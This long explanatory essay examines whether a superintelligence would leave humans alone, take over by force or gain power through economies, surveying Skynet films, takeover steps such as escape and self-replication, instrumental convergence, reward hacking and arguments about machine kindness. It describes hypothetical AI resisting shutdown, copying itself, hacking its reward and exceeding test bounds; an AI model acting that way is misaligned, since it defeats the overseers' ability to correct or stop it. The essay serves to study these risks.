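# Would a superintelligent machine ignore humans, seize control by force, or gain power through economies and governments?

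## Three claims about what a superintelligent machine would do

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that greatly outperforms humans in almost every intellectual task. People have worried about such machines for nearly as long as electronic computers have existed. In 1951, Alan Turing remarked that machines might at some stage take control. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about how a superintelligence would treat humans. Some expect it to leave them alone because it would have no reason to concern itself with their affairs. Films such as *The Terminator* have made familiar the idea that a machine would instead attack its makers. Many researchers worry more that AI systems, or the people who own them, will gain power through markets, public opinion and the state.

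### The basic terms

Some definitions of superintelligence are stricter than others. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has petitioned for a halt to the development of superintelligence, defines it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Both definitions appear in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. A machine that beat nearly every specialist at that specialist's own work would be a superintelligence, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster is not.

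Nobody has fixed a threshold for superintelligence, so people can dispute how near it is. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", which Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* treats as one executive's assessment, not proof. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner calls AI systems "already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, though they still fall short in aspects of common sense. This unevenness matters because a system might not need to surpass people at everything to be dangerous. Turner singles out persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as the abilities of concern.

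The phrase now also has an official meaning largely unrelated to these claims. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that an order of 29 September 2026 makes "Super Intelligence" the US federal government's preferred term for AI in general. The order's definition, reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which seems broad enough to include a program that recommends films. A US official who writes "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean only existing software.

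An agent is an AI system that takes actions to pursue a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that it does so with little or no human oversight. A system that compares fares, picks a flight and pays for it is acting as an agent, while a chatbot that explains how to book one is not. Words such as "goal" and "pursue" do not imply feelings here. The report defines the relevant abilities only by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and makes no assumption about whether the system is conscious.

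Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The intended goal and the learned one had produced the same behaviour during training, so nobody could have told from watching the agent which goal it had learned. Misalignment can also arise when developers train a system on a flawed measure of what they want. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers.

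An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. The machine would pursue electricity as an instrumental goal because it needs power to keep counting. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return, which hardly anyone cares about for its own sake. People with very different aims all file because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most of those aims.

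Bostrom drew two theses from this distinction. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have the goal of counting grains of sand forever. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek some of the same means, such as survival. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which ones engineers will build.

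### What Skynet does in the films

In *The Terminator* (1984), the company Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet for the American military's nuclear command. According to a soldier from the future, the military connected Skynet to everything and trusted it to run everything. Skynet became intelligent, judged all humans, Americans as well as Soviets, to be a threat, and started a nuclear war.

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computers, and stealth bombers fitted with its equipment fly without crews and with a perfect record. Congress then passes a bill to fund Skynet. Kellman and Bahr (2026) recount in *James Cameron tried to warn us* that Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, humans no longer take part in decisions on strategic defence, and Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off.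 Skynet fires missiles at Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die.

In this story, a government buys Skynet and, after a successful trial period, passes a law giving it control of the weapons. Skynet doesn't have to escape to get them, and by the time anyone tries to shut it down, it can already retaliate.

The later films change this. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), Skynet spreads through the internet disguised as a computer virus, and the military, not knowing the virus's source, sets Skynet to remove it. The heroes look for a central computer to destroy but find that none exists, because the program runs on thousands of servers around the world. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet is an operating system that links people's devices, though the defence establishment adopts it too. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), nobody builds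 Skynet, and a different AI, designed for cyberwarfare, takes its place. The third film is therefore the first in which Skynet escapes, and even there it starts with a military role and people who trust it.

People now also use the name loosely. Kellman and Bahr report that 22 July 2026 has become known as "Skynet Day" after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, though they add that the Skynet of the films is not imminent.

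### The three claims

In the non-involvement view, a superintelligence would leave humans alone because it would have no reason to deal with them. In the Skynet scenario, an AI escapes its operators' control, spreads, and takes over the world by force. In the influence scenario, AI systems, or those who direct them, gain decisive power through the economy, public opinion or government, without an attack.

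The last two claims both end in takeover, meaning that humans can no longer overrule AI systems on matters that decide humanity's future. Outcomes in which the people who direct the AI keep the decisive power do not count. Most of the research literature uses the related term "loss of control", though its definitions differ slightly. Bengio and colleagues use it only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and notes that even the irreversible cases need not end in extinction, because humanity might survive with no say in its future. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in wording that appears in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower bar by defining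 the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it, a possibility that fits neither scenario. For example, if AI systems wrecked the networks on which power supply and payments depend, people would lose control of events, but no machine would be ruling in their place.

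The three claims are less exclusive than they look, because the first is about what a machine would care about and the other two are about how it would gain power. The sand-counting machine is indifferent to the islanders, as the non-involvement view supposes. But people disturb the grains when they walk on the beach, builders cart sand away, and someone may one day cut the power. The machine could drive everyone off the island by force, or it could earn money, buy the beachfront and lobby for a law that closes it to visitors. Either way, the islanders would lose their beach even though the machine bears them no ill will. Indifference keeps humans safe only if neither they nor their resources matter to what the machine is doing.

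### The steps in the Skynet scenario

A takeover by force needs several things to go right for the machine, and all of them have to hold.

1. The machine needs a motive. It must pursue something that human control stands in the way of, strongly enough that seizing power looks better than cooperating or waiting. Misalignment could supply this, and so could a person who deliberately instructs the machine to undermine human control.
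2. It must get loose, which means reaching computers or powers that its operators cannot simply take back.
3. It must stay in operation while people look for it. The usual proposal is self-replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers, so that switching off one machine achieves little.
4. It must gain means of force, such as weapons, control over vital infrastructure, or people who will act on its behalf.
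5. It must prevail against resistance from armies, governments and companies, and perhaps from other AI systems that still work for humans.

Bengio and colleagues sort the requirements differently, into capability, propensity (whether a system tends to use its capabilities harmfully) and deployment environment. The third deserves attention because people control it. It covers how critical the systems around the AI are, what channels it can act through, and what its operators permit it to do. An AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. In the film, Skynet doesn't have to escape or fight for weapons because Cyberdyne's customers gave it the most critical system in the country, every channel and full permission.

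The probability that all five steps happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If each of these probabilities is 50 percent, the product is about 3 percent; if each is 90 percent, it is about 59 percent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that moderate disagreements about each step can lead to a large disagreement about the whole. The calculation can also mislead. A machine able to get out of a well-guarded laboratory is probably good at hiding too, so the later probabilities should be higher than they would be for a machine picked at random. The product also covers only one attempt, and there may be many systems and many attempts, which would raise the chance that at least one succeeds. However, a failed attempt would make later ones less likely to succeed, since it warns people and gives them a reason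 to tighten their defences.

### The steps in the influence scenario

The influence scenario has fewer steps, and none of them requires an AI to break a rule. Nor does it require a superintelligence.

1. Adoption comes first: firms, officials and private persons hand tasks and decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper, faster or better. Bengio and colleagues name economic incentives, strategic pressure and the expectation of a lasting advantage for early adopters as forces behind such decisions.
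2. Dependence follows when people lose the skill, the staff or the habit of doing the work themselves.
3. Finally people lose the power to reverse the change. They may keep a formal right to switch the systems off, but can no longer afford to use it.

A tax authority could go through all three. It starts using AI to assess tax returns and lays off its assessors over the next ten years. By the time it discovers that the assessments are biased, no one on staff can do them by hand.

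Small-scale evidence supports the second step. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6 percent after three months of working with it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Both studies looked at individuals doing single tasks. Some researchers argue that such losses could add up until people can no longer oversee AI in critical sectors, but Bengio and colleagues describe effects on that scale as highly speculative. They call this kind of outcome "passive" loss of control, as opposed to active loss of control, where AI systems themselves undermine oversight.

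The scenario also has two versions, which differ in who ends up with the power. In gradual disempowerment, human influence declines as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people, and no one in particular necessarily gains from it. In power concentration, a few people gain outsized power because they control capable AI. This does not require misalignment: a perfectly obedient AI would not seize power for itself, but people could still use it to gain power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, expects that if companies did manage to control superintelligent systems, they would create "the most intense concentration of power in human history".

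### What evidence can show about a machine that does not exist

Nobody can test a superintelligence, so all the evidence about one is indirect. Philosophical argument can establish that a behaviour is possible, or that it follows from certain assumptions, but not that anyone will build a machine that fits those assumptions. Feasibility analysis can estimate the computers, money or weapons a takeover would need, but it is weaker on methods that no human has thought of. Experiments show what present systems do under known conditions, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Real incidents avoid that problem, but they involve weaker machines, and the record contains only those that somebody noticed. Measurements of the economy or of public opinion can track how far adoption has gone, but they are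 much less useful for judging whether people could still undo it. Surveys record beliefs, and no expert has a track record of forecasting what a superintelligence does.

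## Arguments that a superintelligence would leave humans alone

A superintelligence that was indifferent to humans could still harm them by taking land or resources they need, so indifference is not enough reason to expect it to leave them alone. Defenders of the non-involvement view have offered other reasons. The machine might find better resources elsewhere, take no interest in creatures so far beneath it, be satisfied with tampering with its own reward, want very little in the first place, or come to understand that harming people is wrong.

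### Better resources elsewhere

Zeljko Svedic, a software entrepreneur, starts from the causes of conflict.

1. Rational agents fight only over resources that are scarce and worth more than the fight would cost.
2. Humans need air, water, farmland and mild weather, whereas a machine would prefer cold, vacuum and constant sunlight, and space has plenty of all three.
3. A superintelligence would therefore have nothing to fight humans over, unless they provoked it by trying to control it.

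Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, also expects machines to take an interest in space. In a keynote address that TelecomTV's *Moonshot* reports, he predicted that AIs will notice that most resources are there rather than in Earth's "thin film of biosphere".

The figures support him. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6,370 kilometres. Each square metre of that disc receives about 1,360 watts of sunlight, for a total of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion.

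Svedic's second premise is weaker. A computer in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, and a surface at room temperature radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre. A data centre drawing one gigawatt would need roughly a square kilometre of radiator panels, even with both faces radiating. A superintelligence could presumably build these, but it would first have to launch them from Earth, where the chip factories, power stations and rockets are. For some time, it would therefore need electricity and land that people also use.

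Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, replies that the machine can take both Earth and space, as long as what it gets from Earth is worth more than the effort of getting it. He points out that living things contain usable energy, and guesses that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times what a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day, though he admits he had not checked the figure for years. Even if he is right, all life on Earth holds only as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 0.4 milliseconds, so this fuel could matter only to a machine that was still short of power. Losing sunlight is the bigger problem, because a machine that surrounded the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere) would leave Earth to freeze even if it never touched the planet.

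Soares also argues that a superintelligence would have a reason to get rid of humans because people who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real competitor. He thinks getting rid of humans would be easier for the machine than watching them forever. This argument seems weaker than his point about sunlight. A machine that could exterminate humanity could probably also spare the resources to guard it. Machines would also be much better than humans at building new superintelligences, so other machines would be a greater threat to it than people. The argument is strongest early on, when the machine is not yet secure and guarding billions of people would use up much of its resources.

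### The price of leaving Earth some sunlight

Svedic's argument could survive Soares's reply if Earth's share of the sunlight were too small to bother with. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that the share's small size doesn't help. He compares the machine to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion would be $77.18, but Arnault does not send $77.18 to whoever asks for it, because being able to afford it doesn't make him want to. Likewise, a machine that left a gap in its collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else it cares about. It would have no reason to accept that loss unless it cared about something on Earth.

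Humans could buy sunlight from a superintelligent machine only if they used it to make something the machine valued more than whatever it could make with the same light. Similarly, horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but that work did not always cover the cost of their hay. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the hours one country works for its hot dogs and buns from 26 to 25, and the other's from 50 to 45. But Ricardo's result compares trade with no trade, not with seizing the other country's land, and it assumes that both countries go on existing.

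Yudkowsky agrees that keeping humans alive would take few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. His only objection is that the machine would have to want to do it. His opponents reply that even a very weak preference would be enough, because so little is needed.

The best-known version of this reply comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a debate with Soares reproduced in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* Christiano defines an agent's kindness as the share of its resources it would spend helping weak agents get what they want. He thinks humans collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on this. As he understands them, Soares and Yudkowsky are about 90 percent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.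 Christiano asks what could justify such confidence, since the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed is at least a million times kinder than that.

A millionth of the Sun's output is more than 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A trillionth is less than Earth receives, but it still comes to about 48 kilowatts for every living person. A machine that left humans only that trillionth could therefore let the oceans freeze and still keep everyone alive in heated shelters.

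Christiano also argues that if many separate causes each made humans a little kinder, a different kind of mind will probably have some causes of its own. He is responding to Yudkowsky, who has listed about ten accidents of human history that made people kind, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand others, and who concludes that a machine would be unlikely to repeat them. Developers train AI systems to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for appearing kind. Christiano concedes that evolution shaped human kindness before humans were very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become cleverer, so if kindness lowers a system's score during that training, the training will eventually remove it.

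Soares answers that "kindness" could mean many different things. A machine might spend a trillionth of its resources on granting wishes, and only the most careful people would choose wishes that left them alive and well. A machine that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would still have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense either. He thinks that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it about friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. He expects that most of the ways a very powerful agent could care about weak creatures would go badly for those creatures. He is not sure he would put his confidence above 90 percent.

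In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs had already seized all power. He thinks sparing humans would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, losing them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He gives about an 85 percent chance that the AIs care at least slightly about keeping humans alive, or that someone else compensates them for doing so, and a 20 percent chance that slight concern is not enough. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 70 percent chance that slight concern saves most people from the expansion.

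Greenblatt describes several ways slight concern for humans could fail to protect them. An impatient machine might see even a month's delay as a large loss. Machines racing one another might be unable to agree on a pause, so any machine that spared humans would fall behind. A machine might also never get round to sparing humans, much as human organisations rarely carry out tiny, cheap projects unrelated to their main work. And slight concern would not stop a machine that found killing people useful for taking power. Overall, he estimates about a 25 percent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

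Other people who accept his framework reach quite different conclusions. One reader who commented on the notes put the chance that the machines would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either few deaths or outright extinction, because humans would fight back as factories spread over their land unless they lost all power almost at once. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"* objects that a machine could slightly prefer that humans survive and still give them nothing, because it prefers every alternative use of the resources a little more. In the same exchange, a defender of the argument replies that by slight caring he means a willingness to make small sacrifices when a decision comes up. He grants that a machine that cared only about how matter ends up arranged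 might not make them. His reply makes the claim clearer but harder to defend, since the machine now needs a fairly particular kind of motive.

A machine that did not care about humans at all might still spare them if it expected a reward. David Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity succeeds in building a superintelligence that shares its values, it should later run many convincing simulations of worlds like ours. If an AI took over a simulated world and spared the humans in it, the simulation's creators would give it ten real planets. An AI that harmed the humans would get, at best, a computer to run on. An AI that takes over the real world cannot be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. If it values all planets equally, it loses one planet by sparing Earth in reality and gains ten by doing so in a simulation,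 so it should spare Earth whenever it thinks the chance of being simulated is above one in eleven.

Soares objected to an earlier proposal of this kind, arguing that futures in which humans succeed may be far too rare. If success now depended on 75 coin flips all landing right, it would happen in only about one future in 4 × 10²², and the humans in it would have too few resources to obtain much for humans in the others. Matolcsi answers that the outcome may have been much more open 200 years ago, and that humans who succeed in histories that split from ours that early could also contribute resources. He may be right, but his scheme also requires the machine to take such reasoning seriously and to commit to sparing humans before it is clever enough to find out whether anyone is watching.

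Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system does not protect anyone by itself. But sparing humans would take such a small share of its resources that the outcome could depend on a preference too weak for any test to detect. Neither side can measure that preference. Christiano generalises from a single species, and Soares relies on a view about how many kinds of caring are possible.

### As people treat ants

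Schmidhuber also has an argument that does not depend on where the resources are. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he expects superintelligent AIs to be mostly interested in other superintelligent AIs, just as politicians are mostly interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. He expects them to be about as interested in humans as humans are in ants. People are much cleverer than ants but have not set out to kill them, and Schmidhuber says that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people.

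The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to make the opposite point. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quotes his example of someone running a hydroelectric project who finds an anthill in the area to be flooded. They don't hate ants, and may be building the dam to help the environment, but the ants drown anyway. Indifference makes things worse for the ants here, since someone who found them fascinating might move the nest.

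Ants as a group survive this treatment because they are small, numerous, quick to replace their losses and able to live in the cracks of a human city. Humans have few of these advantages. They need large areas of farmland and a stable climate, and they take about two decades to raise a child. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply once people had cars. The horses that remain are kept largely because some people enjoy having them. The ant comparison is also about the survival of the species, and few people would be reassured that humanity will survive if their own city will be flooded.

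Schmidhuber has also described a future that fits badly with his reassurance. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicted that once somebody publishes a workable recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give their machines many different goals, often partly in conflict with those of humans, and that physical resources will help to decide which machines multiply. If he is right, the machines will pay attention mostly to one another, but as rivals. A machine that left land and energy unused would risk losing them to a rival. The contest could also harm humans who take no part in it, just as human wars have ruined farmland that belonged to neither army.

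### The Lebowski theorem

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement. A program gives the system's behaviour a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task the designers intended. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has jokingly suggested that no superintelligence will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward. He named this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*.

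Suppose that a superintelligence wants reward and looks for the easiest way to get it. Curing a disease or conquering a planet is hard, but a machine that understands its own workings should find it easy to change the number in its memory that records the reward. According to this argument, the machine will do that and then have no further use for the outside world.

The argument works only for a machine that wants the reward signal itself. Suppose an office-cleaning robot gets its score from a camera on the ceiling. A robot that wants the score would tape a photograph of a spotless floor over the lens, but doing so would not help a robot that wants clean floors. Both robots would behave the same way until they found out how the camera worked. Training may also produce a robot that wants neither the score nor clean floors, like the agent that ignored the coin.

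Pleasure helped teach our ancestors what to eat and whom to love, and some people pursue it directly, for example with drugs. But many others would refuse a device that made them feel permanently successful while their children went hungry, because they want their children to be fed and the feeling would not substitute for that.

A machine that seeks only to maximize its reward signal may still be dangerous. After it sets its reward to the maximum, it can still lose that reward if somebody turns off the power, repairs the reward program or wipes the memory. If the chance of this is 1 percent each year, the machine can expect about 100 years of maximum reward. Cutting the chance to 0.1 percent raises that to about 1,000 years. A machine that adds up its future reward therefore has a strong reason to guard its hardware and power supply against people who could interfere with them. If the reward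 has no upper limit, the machine also has a reason to acquire more hardware, because a bigger memory can store a bigger number.

Bach could answer that it would be even easier for the machine to edit itself so that it stops worrying about the future. But it would decide whether to do that by its present preferences, and a machine that now wants centuries of reward would count the edit as a loss. The Lebowski theorem is most likely to hold for a machine that cares only about the next moment, because such a machine would have little reason to plan for anything, including its own defence.

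Matolcsi is more hopeful about machines that want to protect their reward. They would gain very little from one more planet but value their own survival highly, so he thinks humans could strike a good bargain with them. In his scheme, such a machine might even hand power to a successor that shared human values, in return for a promise to keep the original machine running. This is plausible if the machine trusts the promise; otherwise, it would have to guard itself.

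### A machine that wants to rest

The writer Alberto Romero has imagined a superintelligence that wants only to rest. This idea is easier to defend than the Lebowski theorem because it doesn't require the machine to cheat. A goal can be fully achieved, and a machine that wanted only rest might use a little electricity and bother nobody. In another version, the machine withdraws into a virtual world it has made, where it can have anything it wants without competing for anything outside.

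A superintelligence that retreated into a virtual world would still need physical computers to run it. If it wanted that world to be larger, more detailed or longer-lasting, it would need more computers and more power, and would compete with everyone else for them. Retreat keeps humans safe only if the machine is also content with a world of a fixed size, so this argument adds little to the argument that a superintelligence would be content with limited resources.

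Yudkowsky answers that companies would keep building AIs even if one left humans alone. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never troubled anyone, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped there, Meta or some other company would carry on. Some people stop working after they have earned a million dollars, but that does not prevent others from becoming billionaires. Every superintelligence would have to be content, and companies have commercial reasons to get rid of that contentment.

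He also doubts that a relaxed machine could do what companies want from it, such as curing cancer. Companies train AI systems to notice their errors, backtrack and try another way, which he sees as the beginning of tenacity. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests of its o1 model, the target program had failed to start, so the model found a way to start it and read out the answer. He makes the same point with Stockfish, a chess program that feels nothing but still fights for every pawn because doing so helps it win. A version that occasionally let its opponent have a pawn could be built, but it would take extra work.

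Stockfish is also evidence that a machine can pursue a task tenaciously without seeking unlimited resources. It has been far better at chess than any human for years, but it has no aims beyond the game and has never tried to get more computers in order to play better. OpenAI's model did go outside the exercise its designers had set, but it too stopped when it had the answer. A company that wants a cure for cancer would be satisfied with a machine that works tirelessly on cancer and then waits for its next assignment.

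Yudkowsky has two more technical replies to this. If training gives a machine a hundred different goals, he expects that a little more energy could always serve at least one of them slightly better. His second reply concerns machines that aim only for a good enough result. A machine that aims for a 95 percent chance of a quiet century could use modest means, but it could also build a far more ambitious machine and order it to guarantee the quiet. Either option would meet its goal, and the second might even be less work. Both replies identify ways a machine with limited goals could still seek more, but neither indicates how often this would happen. A designer who knew about these problems could also try to build a machine that prefers to have few effects on the world.

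### Moral insight

People sometimes hope that a superintelligence would be too wise to harm anyone. This hope is common enough that *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists it among the questions the book answers. The argument from wisdom needs more premises than the other arguments.

1. Some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Philosophers call this view moral realism.
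2. A superintelligence would discover far more truths than humans have, including moral ones.
3. Anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong has a motive not to do it.
4. Killing people, or taking what they need to live, is wrong.
5. A superintelligence would therefore have a motive to leave people and their means of life alone.

The orthogonality thesis is a reply to the third premise. If the thesis is true, a machine could know everything about right and wrong and still have the goal of counting sand. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill helps an agent achieve its goals but does not determine what those goals are. For example, a good confidence trickster understands very well how his victims will suffer, and uses that understanding to rob them.

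A moral realist can answer that the trickster can predict what his victims will say and do but hasn't grasped why their suffering matters, and that he would stop if he had. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case that makes this easier to believe. A man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His planning may be flawless, but his reasoning still seems to have gone wrong. If goals themselves can be unreasonable, then there are some goals that a perfectly reasoning mind would not have.

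Bostrom discusses Parfit's case and can accept that the man is irrational, because Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence in the narrow sense and the man could still be a brilliant planner. Even if moral facts exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might be superb at planning but lack the ability to grasp them. Such a machine could defeat an army even though it would be defective by the realist's standards.

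So the realist has to show that moral understanding comes along with the skills that would make a machine powerful. Human history offers some support, since societies that learned more science also abolished slavery and passed laws against cruelty to animals. But the same societies built factory farms and nuclear weapons. Language models can already explain the main theories of ethics, so a machine can have moral knowledge, but people disagree about whether that knowledge would influence what a far more capable machine does. Schmidhuber rejects the first premise as well. He thinks the machines that survive will decide afterwards which values were "good", because only survivors can promote their values.

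The fourth premise is also doubtful, because a machine that discovered moral truths and acted on them might still not leave humans alone. If it judged famine, war or factory farming to be terrible, it would have reason to interfere in human affairs constantly. If the correct moral theory required it to produce as much happiness as possible, it might conclude that the matter in human bodies could support happier minds than ours. Morality would lead it to leave humans alone only if the correct theory gave great weight to letting others run their own lives. Many people hold a morality like that, and it may be right, but the argument from insight does not show that it is.

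### What the machine would have to want

Each of the five arguments depends on a different assumption about the machine's goals: that it has no use for the small share of sunlight that reaches Earth, that its projects don't need human land, that it wants only immediate reward, that its wants can be permanently satisfied, or that it has moral reasons to leave humans alone. The replies also depend on assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the machine can always use more resources and that it cares too little about humans to give any up.

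These arguments support one another less than their number might suggest, because they describe machines that behave in incompatible ways. One colonises the solar system, another rests, a third is absorbed in its own reward signal, and a fourth studies ethics. At best, these are different harmless machines, any of which somebody might build.

It would also not be enough for one superintelligence to be harmless. If people built ten, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of leaving humans alone, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 35 percent. The first machine could improve these odds by stopping anyone from building a dangerous successor, as Matolcsi asks of the AIs in his simulations. But it would then be deeply involved in human affairs, because it would be deciding what humans may build.

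## Arguments about whether it would want power and fight for it

A superintelligence might be harmless because it has no wish to rule. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued this in their 2019 essay "Don't Fear the Terminator". They suggested that people readily imagine anything clever will want to be in charge because humans are social primates whose ancestors competed for rank. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that natural selection gave humans both intelligence and an urge to dominate, but that these are separate traits and an engineer can build a machine with intelligence and no such urge.

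*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a more detailed version of this argument. Organisms that took resources from their rivals left more descendants, which is why animals that live in groups have pecking orders and why human history is full of coups. AI systems survive in the market by pleasing their users. Heylighen expects this to produce flattery rather than ambition, and he worries more about chatbots that encourage a user's delusions than about chatbots that plot. He adds that a living thing has to find food or die, whereas an AI system does nothing to restore its electricity if the supply fails.

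This is a good reason not to expect a machine to crave status or resent its makers. But what a system becomes depends on what its developers reward, and Heylighen himself describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution. Developers who reward a system for finishing long tasks despite obstacles are selecting for skill at getting around them, and those obstacles can include a power cut or a cautious supervisor.

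### Power as a means

People who disagree with LeCun and Pinker usually grant that a machine would have no inborn urge to dominate. Bostrom thinks an artificial mind could resemble a human mind far less than a space alien's would, because the alien, like us, would have evolved. He still expects machines to seek power, because power helps with so many goals that a machine could pursue it without valuing it for its own sake. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

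The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made the argument in 2008. In a passage that Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, he predicted that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and gather resources, unless its designers took special precautions. He called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge like hunger, whereas the machine only needs to be able to work out what would help it win.

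Almost any long-term goal gives a machine a reason to survive and to stop people from changing that goal. A machine that wants to count grains of sand, for example, will probably count fewer if people give it a different goal. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the goal is more fundamental than surviving, because losing one of a program's many copies matters little as long as the others keep pursuing the same goal.

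Philosophers have challenged parts of the argument that a superintelligent machine would seek power. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent is not required to preserve its goals. Even if that is right, a machine might still be unlikely to drop them. The larger dispute is over how often power is worth having, and whether a machine would accept the effort and risk of getting it.

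### Counting outcomes

A small example shows how one might prove that most goals favour staying on. Suppose a machine can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among four others. Nobody knows what the machine values, so we assign each of the five outcomes a random value. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the machine's favourite, and since four of the five require staying on, staying on is best in four cases out of five. If the machine could choose among 99 outcomes by staying on, that would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

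Alex Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) explains and criticises. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by how much value an agent could expect to get from it, averaged over the values the agent might have. In the example, if each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then on average being switched off is worth 0.5 and the best of four outcomes is worth 0.8, so a running machine has more power.

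The theorem holds even when values are not spread evenly. For any set of values, it covers every way of swapping them among the possible states of the world. If one position offers all the futures that another does, once the states are relabelled, plus some others, then at least as many of the swapped versions favour the position with more futures as favour the other. For instance, a machine that assigns 3 to being off and at most 2 to any other state will let people switch it off. If that 3 is swapped with the value of a state the machine can reach only by staying on, the machine will prefer to stay on.

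The example assumes that the machine always takes the best option, that resisting shutdown has no downside for it, that it can reach any of the four outcomes if it stays on, and that its training has not made some values more likely than others. Developers work hard to make the last assumption false. If training made shutdown the machine's favourite outcome half the time, staying on would be best in only half the cases, however many other outcomes were available.

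Another limit is that the result concerns keeping options open, which an agent could do without taking over or hurting anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

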